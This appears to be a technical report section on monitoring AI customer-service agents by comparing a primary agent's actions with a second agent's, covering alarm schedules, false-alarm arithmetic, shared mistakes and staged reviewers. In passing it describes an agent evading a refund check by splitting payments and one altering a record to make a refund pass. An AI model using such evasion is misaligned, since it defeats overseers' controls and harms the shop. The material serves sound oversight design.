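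Runs often diverge early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that when coding agents repeated a task, their text began to differ within the first 1% of the run. A single different word may not change an action, but it affects the probability of every later word. In Mehta's experiment, pairs of Llama runs agreed 38% of the time at the first step, 27% at the second and 13% at the third.

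An operator can compare the agents at every step, by having the second agent propose each next step from the primary agent's history, or at the end, after both have run separately. The operator can also compare them at agreed checkpoints, or only before steps that are costly or hard to undo.

### Every step, from a shared history

If the second agent receives the primary agent's history before each step, both agents choose their next action given the same history. The second agent proposes actions without carrying them out, so a benign difference at one step doesn't lead to others. In R1, the agents differ only at the second step. Once the second agent sees that the primary agent has read the policy, it also proposes looking up the order.

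The alarm can come before a harmful step takes effect. In R2, the primary agent proposes the refund as its fourth step and the second agent proposes the eligibility check. In R3, they propose $100 and $85 at the fifth step. The second agent makes one proposal per step, so it takes roughly as much model computation as a second full run, but it doesn't need its own copy of the environment.

However, comparing actions at every step creates more chances for a false alarm. Bouchard and Chauhan took 647 decisions from GPT-4o mini's airline runs and had the same model choose its next action five more times at each one. On average, 92% of the new choices named the same action as the original. A run had about 13 decisions, so resampling each decision once would produce about one mismatch per run. If the mismatches were independent, about two-thirds of runs would have at least one. Two separately built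 agents would probably differ more often.

These mismatches were also a poor guide to which runs failed. The best of five ways of scoring them had an AUROC of 0.588, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing whole runs did better, with a best score of 0.647 for the same model, GPT-4o mini (95% interval 0.461 to 0.810). The highest airline score from whole runs was 0.868, but it came from a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.588.

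The fixed-history test covered one model and 50 tasks, only 12 of which succeeded, and Bouchard and Chauhan call it underpowered. It also measured failure, not harm, so a run like R2 would count as a success. Because the test compared only the names or types of actions, a $100 refund would match an $85 one. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a second agent would catch R2 or R3.

A version that takes less compute compares only the first step, before the histories can differ. Its average AUROC across τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom tasks was only 0.54, because the first action is usually a message to the user. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the AUROC was exactly 0.50, as it would be if every run started with the same kind of action. For gpt-oss-20b on the Berkeley tool-use tasks, it was 0.714, but the model solved only 10 of the 200 tasks.

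Comparing runs at the second step instead of the first doesn't seem to help much. Mehta found that agreement at the second step predicted whether the most common answer was right with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 for agreement between final answers. Runs that begin alike can still diverge later. *AgentDiff* (2026) reworded agents' tasks and found that the first step stayed about as similar whether the changes were to words that carry meaning or to presentation, but changes to words that carry meaning made the agents' reasoning drift more from the second step on. At the refund desk, all four runs start by verifying the customer, so comparing first steps would show no difference between them.

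### Two complete runs

If both agents run separately to the end, the operator can compare everything they did and the records they left. This requires a full second run in a copied environment, with someone or something to play the customer. The alarm comes only after the last step, when the shop has already paid the refund in R2 and lost $15 in R3. Bouchard and Chauhan warn of the same problem with their own scores, which they calculated only for completed runs. Comparing at the end therefore suits testing before deployment better than live supervision, unless the desk holds all payments until both runs finish.

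The runs may also have different lengths, so the comparator has to work out which steps belong together. *AgentLTL* does this with a weighted edit distance. Let $C_{i,j}$ be the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ steps of one run with the first $j$ steps of the other:

$$C_{i,j} = \min\{C_{i-1,j-1}+s_{ij},\; 1+C_{i-1,j},\; 1+C_{i,j-1}\}$$

The first option pairs step $i$ with step $j$. The other two each leave one step unpaired, for a penalty of 1. The penalty for a pair, $s_{ij}$, is 0 if the calls are identical, 0.5 if only the arguments differ, and 1 if the tools differ. Tracing the lowest-penalty choices backwards shows which steps are paired.

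In R2, pairing steps by number would match the refund with the eligibility check and the reply with the refund, leaving the second agent's reply unpaired. The alignment leaves only the eligibility check unpaired, for a total distance of 1. This total is no better than ordinary edit distance for deciding when to raise an alarm, since it is 0.5 for R3 and 2 for R1. The alignment is useful because it identifies pairs worth examining, such as the $85 and $100 refunds.

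Dynamic time warping, which *TRACER* (2026) uses to compare conversations, lets one step match several as long as the steps stay in sequence. This works well when an agent looks up the same order three times. But if the primary agent refunds $85 twice and the second agent refunds it once, both refunds could match the single one without adding to the measured divergence, so steps that move money should be matched one to one.

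*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) first uses time warping to align phases of the same type across runs. Within each phase, it matches passages of reasoning by their wording and compares the tool calls that follow. At the refund desk, R1's swap would fall within an information-gathering phase, so it needn't affect the comparison of payments. Matching reasoning is harder with separately built agents, which may word their reasoning differently or not reveal it.

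The first difference between two runs often matters most, because later ones may be its consequences. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), a study of a company's document-search system, looks for the first difference only when the two runs' results are not equivalent. When both runs make several searches at once, it pairs the most similar searches first and judges the step by the least similar pair. Checking the results first avoids flagging runs that take different steps but reach equivalent results. However, a comparator that did this would never examine R2, because R2 ends with the right refund.

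### Agreed checkpoints

Designers of N-version software faced the same problem when programs had to make a series of decisions. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives the example of two trains that need the same stretch of track. Stopping either train is safe, but all the programs must choose the same one. The specification therefore includes "cross-check points" at which the programs vote before they continue. They must also agree on the whole set of signals, because separate votes on each signal could combine incompatible choices.

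Cross-check points constrain how each team designs its program, which could make the programs more alike. Bishop considers it unclear how much this reduces diversity, because most of the faults in the experiments came from particular modules and from what programmers knew or misunderstood. Many systems that control equipment continuously can work without such points because readings from the equipment keep the programs roughly in agreement, but two agents in separate copies of the environment get no such correction.

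For agents, a checkpoint can compare what each one has established rather than the steps it took. The refund desk could place a checkpoint just before payment, covering the customer's identity, the order's eligibility and the amount each agent intends to pay. R1 would pass. R2 would fail because the primary agent has no eligibility result, and R3 would fail because the amounts differ. If the checkpoint covered only the price and the fee, R3 would pass and the shop would lose the $15. The software also has to block payment until the checkpoint is complete. Otherwise, an agent that skips a check could skip the checkpoint too.

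After a checkpoint, the second agent can copy the primary agent's records so that both start the next part of the task from the same point. Comparing at checkpoints still requires most or all of a second run, and it may flag a harmful step late. If there is a checkpoint after every $k$ steps and harmful steps are equally likely at any point, the average delay between a harmful step and the next checkpoint is $(k-1)/2$ steps.

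Regular intervals may not be the best choice. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested when to have a verifier compare a coding agent's possible actions:

| When the verifier ran | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost compared with no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the agent finished up | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29× |
| While the agent wrote the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35× |
| Every five steps | 21% | 75.0% | Not given |

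The differences in tasks solved are small and don't measure harm. But the regular checks examined about five times as many steps as the checks at the end and did no better.

### Only before costly steps

The operator can also list the steps that are expensive or hard to undo, and consult the second agent only when the primary agent proposes one. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which checks agents' actions against a fixed target, argues that an occasional wrong refusal is acceptable because the agent can try again. The paper assumes agents' mistakes are honest. An agent trying to evade the check might split a large refund into smaller ones, each below the limit that triggers it.

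At the refund desk, the second agent would make one proposal per refund instead of six. The result in R2 depends on what the operator asks the second agent to do. If it has to name the next step from the primary agent's history, it proposes the missing eligibility check and the alarm sounds. If it may run that check itself and continue to its own refund, both agents propose $85 and R2 goes through.

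The table shows what each schedule would do, assuming that the second agent makes no mistakes, calls must match exactly, and complete runs are compared by their steps, ignoring the order of lookups.

| Schedule | R1: policy read first | R2: no eligibility check | R3: $100 refund | R4: passed to a clerk | Second agent's work on a normal refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | False alarm | Step 4, before payment | Step 5, before payment | False alarm | Six proposals |
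| Complete runs | Silent | At the end, after payment | At the end, after payment | False alarm | Full run |
| Checkpoint before payment | Silent | Step 4, before payment | Step 5, before payment | False alarm | Full run |
| Before refunds only | Silent | Step 4, before payment | Step 5, before payment | Silent | One proposal |

Comparing only before refunds gets all four cases right, but it accepts R4 only because a hand-off isn't on the list. For the same reason, it would accept a hand-off that the rules forbade, a search through a stranger's records, or a false statement to the customer. An earlier step can also make the comparison unreliable. If the primary agent changes a delivery date to make a late return eligible, a second agent that trusts the altered record will approve the refund.

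The list should include only steps for which the second agent's answer could change the decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works this out for agents that rely on stored information that may be wrong. Let $K$ be the cost of holding back, $p_{=}$ the probability that a step is wrong if the two agents agree, and $p_{\neq}$ the probability if they differ. For a step that would lose $L$ if wrong, a comparison can be worthwhile only if

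$$\frac{K}{p_{\neq}} < L < \frac{K}{p_{=}}$$

Suppose 3% of returns are ineligible, the second agent judges eligibility correctly 95% of the time, and a hand-off costs $4. The probability that a return is ineligible is then 0.16% if the agents agree and 37% if they differ. Paying the refund is cheaper than a hand-off for refunds below about $11, even if the agents differ, and a hand-off is cheaper for refunds above about $2,460, even if they agree. The comparison wastes money in both ranges. For an $85 refund, the comparison lowers the expected cost from $2.55 to $0.44, so it is worth making if it costs less than $2.11.

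### What the second agent inherits

A shared history lets the two agents answer the same question, but it also exposes the second agent to the primary agent's mistakes. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested this exposure with a simulated investment fund. The agents were told to maximise profit, but messages during the task pressed them to favour low emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but the newer models did not over 30 steps. The newer models then continued GPT-4o-mini's run for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently.

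The takeover test probably overstates the risk for an agent that only proposes the next step, because the newer models inherited GPT-4o-mini's investments as well as its messages. In a related test, most of them invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old holdings. The takeover test also used a single GPT-4o-mini run. Clearer instructions helped at least GPT-5-mini, which kept to the goal consistently only when told that existing holdings counted as part of the budget.

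Warning the second agent about possible errors may not be enough. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that wrong solutions in a model's context led it towards similar errors even when the context flagged those solutions as wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), showing a model only its most recent turns reduced the effect of its own past errors, while telling it to check itself did not fully remove that effect. The shorter history worked because the task didn't depend on older turns, but a refund does depend on them, since the identity check may be several steps back.

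Another option is to remove the primary agent's reasoning and messages but keep the customer's messages and the tool results. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites evidence that leaving out an assistant's earlier replies recovers much of the accuracy that models lose when users reveal a task gradually. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing work in a fresh session, because a model's first output tends to anchor its later judgements.

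*AhaPro* (2026) tested removing earlier reasoning on picture puzzles. Two Qwen models became 31.7 and 38.6 percentage points less likely to keep a wrong answer, but only slightly more likely to find the right one. That could still be enough to raise an alarm, because the second agent only has to avoid repeating the mistake. However, the models also made more errors on puzzles they had been solving correctly, which would cause more false alarms. The experiment was exploratory and started with only 60 and 44 wrong answers.

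In R3, suppose the primary agent has already promised the customer the full $100. A second agent might propose $100 to honour that promise if it reads it, but if it sees only the order, the policy and the eligibility result, it has to work out the amount itself. It can still get the amount wrong if the primary agent opened the wrong policy. The second agent should therefore look up the order and policy itself to calculate the refund, but use the primary agent's log to confirm that the eligibility check took place.

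## How many false alarms and missed harmful steps result?

Even a small false-alarm rate per comparison can produce more false alarms than an operator can review, because agents take many steps and few of them are harmful.

### From steps to tasks

Suppose a comparator raises a false alarm on 1% of acceptable steps, and a typical task has 20 steps. If the false alarms are independent, the share of clean tasks with at least one is

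$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

Suppose one task in 1,000 contains a harmful step, and the comparator catches 90% of these. Out of 100,000 tasks, 100 contain a harmful step, and 90 of them raise a real alarm. The other 99,900 are clean, but about 18,200 of them raise a false alarm. The operator gets about 200 false alarms for each real one. To reduce that to one false alarm per real one, the comparator would have to flag no more than about one acceptable step in 22,000.

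False alarms are unlikely to be fully independent, because an agent that takes an unusual route may differ from the second agent several times in the same task. If false alarms always came in groups of four, only about 5% of clean tasks would have any, but that would still be more than 50 clean tasks flagged for each real alarm.

Making fewer comparisons helps more. If the refund desk compares the agents only once per task, just before the refund, a 1% false-alarm rate per comparison produces about 11 false alarms for each real one. This assumes that the comparator still catches 90% of harmful tasks, which it won't if many of them involve something other than a refund.

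### Precision at realistic fault rates

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If a share $\pi$ of cases is harmful, and the comparator flags a share $d$ of the harmful cases and a share $f$ of the acceptable ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of faults than real traffic, which makes precision look much better than it will be in use. In Mohammadi's test of judges at a simulated support desk, 75% of the runs were faulty. The table shows precision recalculated for lower shares of faults.

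| Judge | 75% faulty (the test set) | 5% faulty | 0.1% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, checks each step, observed rates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 14B, checks each step, top of the false-alarm interval | 99% | 55% | 2% |
| 14B, vote of three | 99.6% | 82% | 8% |
| 14B, reply only | 85% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 8B, checks each step | 75% | 5% | 0.1% |

The reply-only judge seems respectable on the test set, but at a 5% fault rate about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

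The step-checking judge's perfect precision is based on only 100 correct runs. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends up to 3.6%, and at that rate nearly half of its alarms would be false if 5% of traffic were faulty. The vote of three flagged only one of 100 correct runs, and that alone lowered its precision to 82%.

An operator who expects one faulty case in 1,000 needs a much larger test. This judge would have to check about 4,300 correct runs without flagging any to show, with the same kind of interval, that at least half of its alarms would be real.

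The correct runs used to estimate precision also have to resemble real ones. In the live runs, the step-checking judge flagged 6 of 13 faulty runs and 4 of the other 47. At those rates, its precision would be about 22% if 5% of traffic were faulty. These counts are small, and some of the four may have had faults that the other checks couldn't detect, but 22% is probably a better guide to live use than the 100% from scripted runs.

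### Choosing a point on the operating curve

Most comparators have a setting, such as a tolerance threshold or the confidence a judge needs before it flags a step, that trades false alarms against missed harmful steps. The operating curve plots the share of harmful steps caught against the share of acceptable steps flagged, for every setting. It runs from 0% for both, where the comparator flags nothing, to 100% for both, where it flags every step. Flagging steps at random gives a straight line between these two points, and a useful comparator's curve lies above that line.

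The best point depends on costs. Let $C$ be the cost of reviewing a false alarm and $M$ the amount that a real alarm saves, after paying for the review. The average saving per step is $\pi d M - (1-\pi) f C$. Dividing by $\pi M$ gives a simpler score:

$$U = d - wf, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi)\,C}{\pi M}$$

The operator should choose the setting with the highest $U$. This means accepting a higher false alarm rate as long as each extra percentage point raises the share of harmful steps caught by at least $w$ percentage points. Never raising an alarm gives $U = 0$, and having a person review every step gives $U = 1-w$.

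*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) uses the same kind of score to study language models that approve or reject an agent's planned actions before they take effect. A second agent could perform this kind of acceptance test. In each correct plan, the researchers replaced one action that changes records with a wrong one. They tried each wrong action on a copy of the database and kept only those that the software would have carried out. Six models then judged the faulty and correct versions of each plan in separate calls.

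The next table gives the models' results when they reviewed one action at a time, and what their precision would be if 5% of actions were harmful. The retail tasks resemble those in τ²-bench, and the multi-app tasks come from AppWorld, a test in which agents use several simulated apps.

| Reviewer | Retail: harmful rejected | Retail: correct rejected | Retail: precision at 5% | Multi-app: harmful rejected | Multi-app: correct rejected | Multi-app: precision at 5% |
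|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 42% | 9% | 82% | 32% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 34% | 6% | 22% | 71% | 34% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 13% | 24% | 91% | 44% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95% | 17% | 23% | 99.5% | 59% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99% | 3% | 62% | 97% | 31% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 10% | 34% | 99.5% | 53% | 9% |

The strongest models caught nearly every harmful action, so their main problem was false alarms. Only Claude Opus 4.8 on the retail tasks would have produced more real alarms than false ones. That result is uncertain because Claude rejected one of only 31 correct retail plans. Its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%, which would lower its precision to 24%. The last three models in the table used a different prompt from the first three, so comparisons between the two groups are only rough.

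Suppose a false alarm costs $2 to review and catching a harmful step saves $100. If 5% of steps are harmful, $w$ is 0.38 and reviewing everything by hand scores 0.62. Four of the six models beat that score on the retail tasks, but Llama (0.61) and the smaller Qwen model (0.32) do not. If only one step in 1,000 is harmful, $w$ is about 20 and every model except Claude scores below zero, so the operator would be better off with no alarm than with any of those models. Claude scores 0.34, but would also fall below zero if its false-alarm rate were above 4.9%.

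Some changes make a reviewer reject more harmful plans and more correct ones, without making it better at telling them apart. When Llama reviewed eight planned retail actions at once, it rejected 97% of the harmful plans, up from 77%, but also 94% of the correct ones. All six models separated harmful plans from correct ones best when they reviewed one or two actions at a time.

The main reason seems to be that the model couldn't see the results of earlier actions, which had not yet run in a longer review. When the researchers supplied those results, Llama's false rejection rate for eight-action plans fell from 94% to 29%. A second agent should therefore see the results of earlier steps before it judges the next one.

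Changing how a judge's votes are counted has a similar effect. Mohammadi found that raising an alarm when any one of three attempts flagged a run, rather than when a majority did, increased the share of invented promises caught from 16% to 36%. But at a 5% fault rate, it lowered overall precision from 82% to 70%.

### Mistakes that both agents make

No setting on the curve helps when both agents make the same mistake, because there is no difference to flag. Knight and Leveson measured how often this happens with programs written by people. In 1984, each of 27 students at two American universities separately wrote a program for the same simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results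 with those of a carefully tested reference program.

The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs:

| Programs failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

If the failures had been independent, this would have happened only about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. Some students had made the same mistake. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others.

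In the published counts, when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 2% of the time. That average is low partly because one program accounted for half of all the failures and usually failed alone. The risk for a particular pair could be much higher. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of the same inputs. An operator comparing these two programs could have missed all of the Virginia program's errors.

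Programs that fail on the same input may give different wrong answers. Each program produced 241 results per input, and a single wrong result counted as a failure. Comparing all 241 results across programs might therefore have revealed some of the shared failures.

### The replication with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools, running 23 models in total, and asked each combination for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

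Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. That is 3.7 times the expected number, against about 10 times in the original experiment, but the failures were more concentrated. In 158 pairs of programs written by different coding tools, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Using a different programming language didn't prevent this either.

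Most of the shared failures came from one geometric error. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle sometimes covers them. The difference in size can be enormous when the points are almost in a straight line. Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle error seems to come more from difficulty than ambiguity, although another fault they found involved an unclear definition.

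The researchers also tested every possible group of three programs with a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. The researchers consider this strong evidence that the approach is useful, but one program with 10,469 failures contributed 218 to the single-program average of 387, so outvoting that program could explain much of the improvement. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting can't remove an error that most of the group shares.

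These agents wrote programs rather than acting on a customer's account, so the figures don't directly apply to a refund desk. But the desk's agents also work from a shared document, its written policy. If a paragraph of that policy is easy to misread, two agents built by different companies could misread it in the same way.

### The limit on detection

Shared mistakes set an upper limit on what any comparison can detect. Let $s$ be the share of the primary agent's harmful steps that the second agent would also take, and let $q$ be the share of the remaining harmful steps on which the comparator raises an alarm. The detection rate is then

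$$d = (1-s)\,q \le 1-s$$

because the comparator raises no alarm when the two steps are the same. If the second agent shares 20% of the harmful steps and the comparator catches 90% of the rest, the detection rate is 72%. Even a perfect comparator could only raise it to 80%.

The same limit applies when the second agent is asked to approve steps, but $s$ is then the share of harmful steps it approves. In the test by Han and colleagues, the smaller Qwen model approved 66% of the harmful retail actions, so an alarm that relied on this model's approval could catch at most 34% of them.

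If we add a third agent and raise an alarm when either of the others disagrees, $s$ falls to the share of harmful steps that all three agents would take. The third agent also adds false alarms, and may not lower $s$ by much if the agents struggle with the same parts of the task. Written rules can do better because they don't depend on disagreement. For example, a rule that blocks any refund without an eligibility check works even if every agent skips the check.

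An operator can estimate $s$ by collecting harmful steps that the primary agent has proposed and asking the second agent what it would do in each situation. If the second agent repeats none of 50 such steps, $s$ could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

### A staged comparator

An operator can combine several methods so that inexpensive ones handle the easy cases and people review only what is left. Suppose the operator compares the agents on 1,000 steps, of which 980 are acceptable and 20 are harmful. Each stage either accepts a step or sends it to the next stage. The rates below are invented, except the judge's miss rate, which is close to the 22% that Bouchard and Chauhan found when one run had succeeded and the other had failed.

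1. **Exact matching** lets a step through if both agents propose the same call. This removes 680 acceptable steps, but also two harmful ones that both agents propose.
2. **State comparison** lets a step through if both proposals would leave the records the same. This removes another 150 acceptable steps. It also removes four harmful ones, such as reading a stranger's order history or telling a customer something false, because they don't change the records.
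3. **An equivalence judge** lets through 120 of the remaining 150 acceptable steps and 3 of the 14 harmful ones.
4. **A person** reviews the other 41 steps and is right about 90% of them.

| After this stage | Acceptable steps still held | Harmful steps still held | Harmful steps let through at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 980 | 20 | |
| Exact matching | 300 | 18 | 2 |
| State comparison | 150 | 14 | 4 |
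| Equivalence judge | 30 | 11 | 3 |
| Human review | 3 | 10 | 1 |

With exact matching alone, a person has to review 318 alarms. The stages reduce this to 41 and raise precision from 6% to 27%. But the system stops only half of the harmful steps, even though no single stage misses more than about a fifth of the harmful steps that reach it.

In general, if stage $i$ wrongly lets through a share $m_i$ of the harmful steps that reach it, and holds a share $f_i$ of the acceptable ones, the combined rates are

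$$d = \prod_i (1-m_i), \qquad f = \prod_i f_i$$

These rates must be measured on the steps that reach each stage. Bouchard and Chauhan's judge wrongly labeled about 7% of equivalent runs as different, but that figure includes easy pairs that the first two stages would have removed. The example therefore assumes that the judge fails to clear 20% of the acceptable steps that reach it.

If each review costs $2, the three automatic stages save $554 compared with having a person review all 318 differences. But that person would have stopped about 16 harmful steps instead of 10. The stages are therefore worthwhile only if a missed harmful step costs less than about $90 on average.

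A better design would let each stage clear only the steps it can check. State comparison can't assess steps that send a message or read a private record, so those should go straight to the judge. If this sent the judge 60 more acceptable steps and the four harmful ones, and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the person would review about 56 steps and stop about 13 harmful ones. The extra reviews would cost about $11 for each additional harmful step stopped.

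The desk should also apply its written rules to all 1,000 steps, including those on which the agents agree. Otherwise, if the agents made the same mistake, exact matching would let it through without any further check.

Adding a check that can raise an alarm by itself never lowers the detection rate, but it can add false alarms. Han and colleagues tried rejecting a retail plan if a model rejected it at any of five review lengths. For all six models, this rejected every harmful plan and every correct one. A cascade of reviews, tuned on the test data, widened the gap between the rejection rates for harmful and correct plans by at most 5 percentage points. It helped in only two of six cases and cost 12% to 23% more. Stages are likely to help more if they examine different things, such as records, messages and rules.

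### The methods compared

The rates in the next table can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different tasks, and some are per step while others are per run. The rates for exact matching, state comparison, written rules and the step-checking judge come from Mohammadi, those for the equivalence judge from Bouchard and Chauhan, and those for model approval from Han and colleagues. The costs exclude running the second agent, which written rules and the step-checking judge don't need.

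| Method | Typical false alarm | Typical miss | Measured rates | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | A different order or route | The same mistake by both agents | Flagged 57% of live runs that passed other checks | Almost none |
| Looser matching and edit distance | A permitted hand-off | A skipped check, or a wrong amount if only tool names count | No comparable figures | Almost none |
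| State comparison | Two good results that differ | A skipped check, a private record read, a false statement | 58% of inserted faults left the outcome correct | A safe copy of the environment |
| Equivalence judge | A permitted but different outcome | A broken rule on the way to the same outcome | Flagged 7% of equivalent pairs; missed 22% of pairs with one failure | One model call per comparison |
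| Tolerance threshold | A large but authorised difference | A small error, or many that add up | False alarms set by the operator; misses not controlled | Past benign pairs |
| Probability floor | A rare but valid step | A bad step that the second agent often takes | Not measured on agents' steps | Access to probabilities, or many repeated runs |
| Value gap | An unusual step that gets too low a rating | A bad step that gets too high a rating | Not measured for this use | Reliable estimates of value |
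| Approval by a model | A good step that it can't confirm | A bad step that it finds plausible | Retail: rejected 3–42% of correct actions; approved 2–66% of harmful ones | One model call per step |
| Step-checking judge | An unusual but valid procedure | An invented promise | Flagged 0 of 100 scripted runs; missed 14% of inserted faults | One model call per run |
| Written rules | An exception nobody wrote down | Anything the rules don't cover | Flagged 0 of 100 scripted runs; missed 33% of inserted faults | Time to write and update the rules |

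The second agent is often the largest cost, so an operator should check that it outperforms a cheaper method. Bouchard and Chauhan also asked agents to assess their own completed runs, which takes one extra model call. These assessments predicted success about as well as the equivalence judge did with three extra runs (an average AUROC of 0.691 against 0.686). The self-assessment figure uses the better of two scores for each model and set of tasks, so it is slightly inflated. An agent is also likely to repeat its own misunderstandings when it assesses itself.

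### Testing a comparator

To measure false alarms, an operator needs benign pairs from real agents, in which both agents attempted the same past cases and reviewers approved what each one did. Scripted runs are too uniform for this, as the results of Mohammadi's fixed-order rule showed.

The source of the correct runs can also bias the result in the other direction. When Han and colleagues used plans drafted by an agent instead of the benchmark's own, false rejections of eight-action plans were about a third as common. Agreement between the two agents doesn't prove that a run is correct. Knight and Leveson criticised earlier experiments for treating agreement between programs as proof of correctness, because an error that both programs shared would have counted as a success.

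To measure misses, the operator can insert one fault into a copy of a correct run. The fault should be one the software would accept, and the operator should rerun the later steps so that their results are consistent with it. The comparator then judges the faulty copy and the original, which gives its paired discrimination.

If the operator inserts a fault into the primary agent's run but reuses the second agent's original proposal, the two agents' actions will always differ. The test then measures $q$ but not $s$, because it can't detect a mistake that both agents share. Asking the second agent for a new proposal after the inserted fault shows whether it goes along with an earlier error. To find out whether it would make the same error independently, the operator needs harmful steps that the primary agent proposed by itself.

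The results should also be split by severity. Han and colleagues inserted three kinds of error into 200 retail plans:

- 40 actions on another customer's records
- 100 actions with a wrong detail, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version
- 60 changes that nobody had requested

A comparator could catch 190 of 200 harmful steps, or 95%, and still miss 10 of the 40 that involve other customers' records. For a shop, those ten misses might matter more than all the comparator's false alarms combined.

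The mix of faults in a test may also differ from the mix in use. Of the agent's 113 real departures from the correct actions in that study, 55 had a wrong detail, 58 were unrequested changes, and none involved another customer. An overall detection rate would therefore give too much weight to an error this agent didn't make. But serious errors can be too rare to appear in a sample of that size, so the operator should still test for them and report their detection rate separately.
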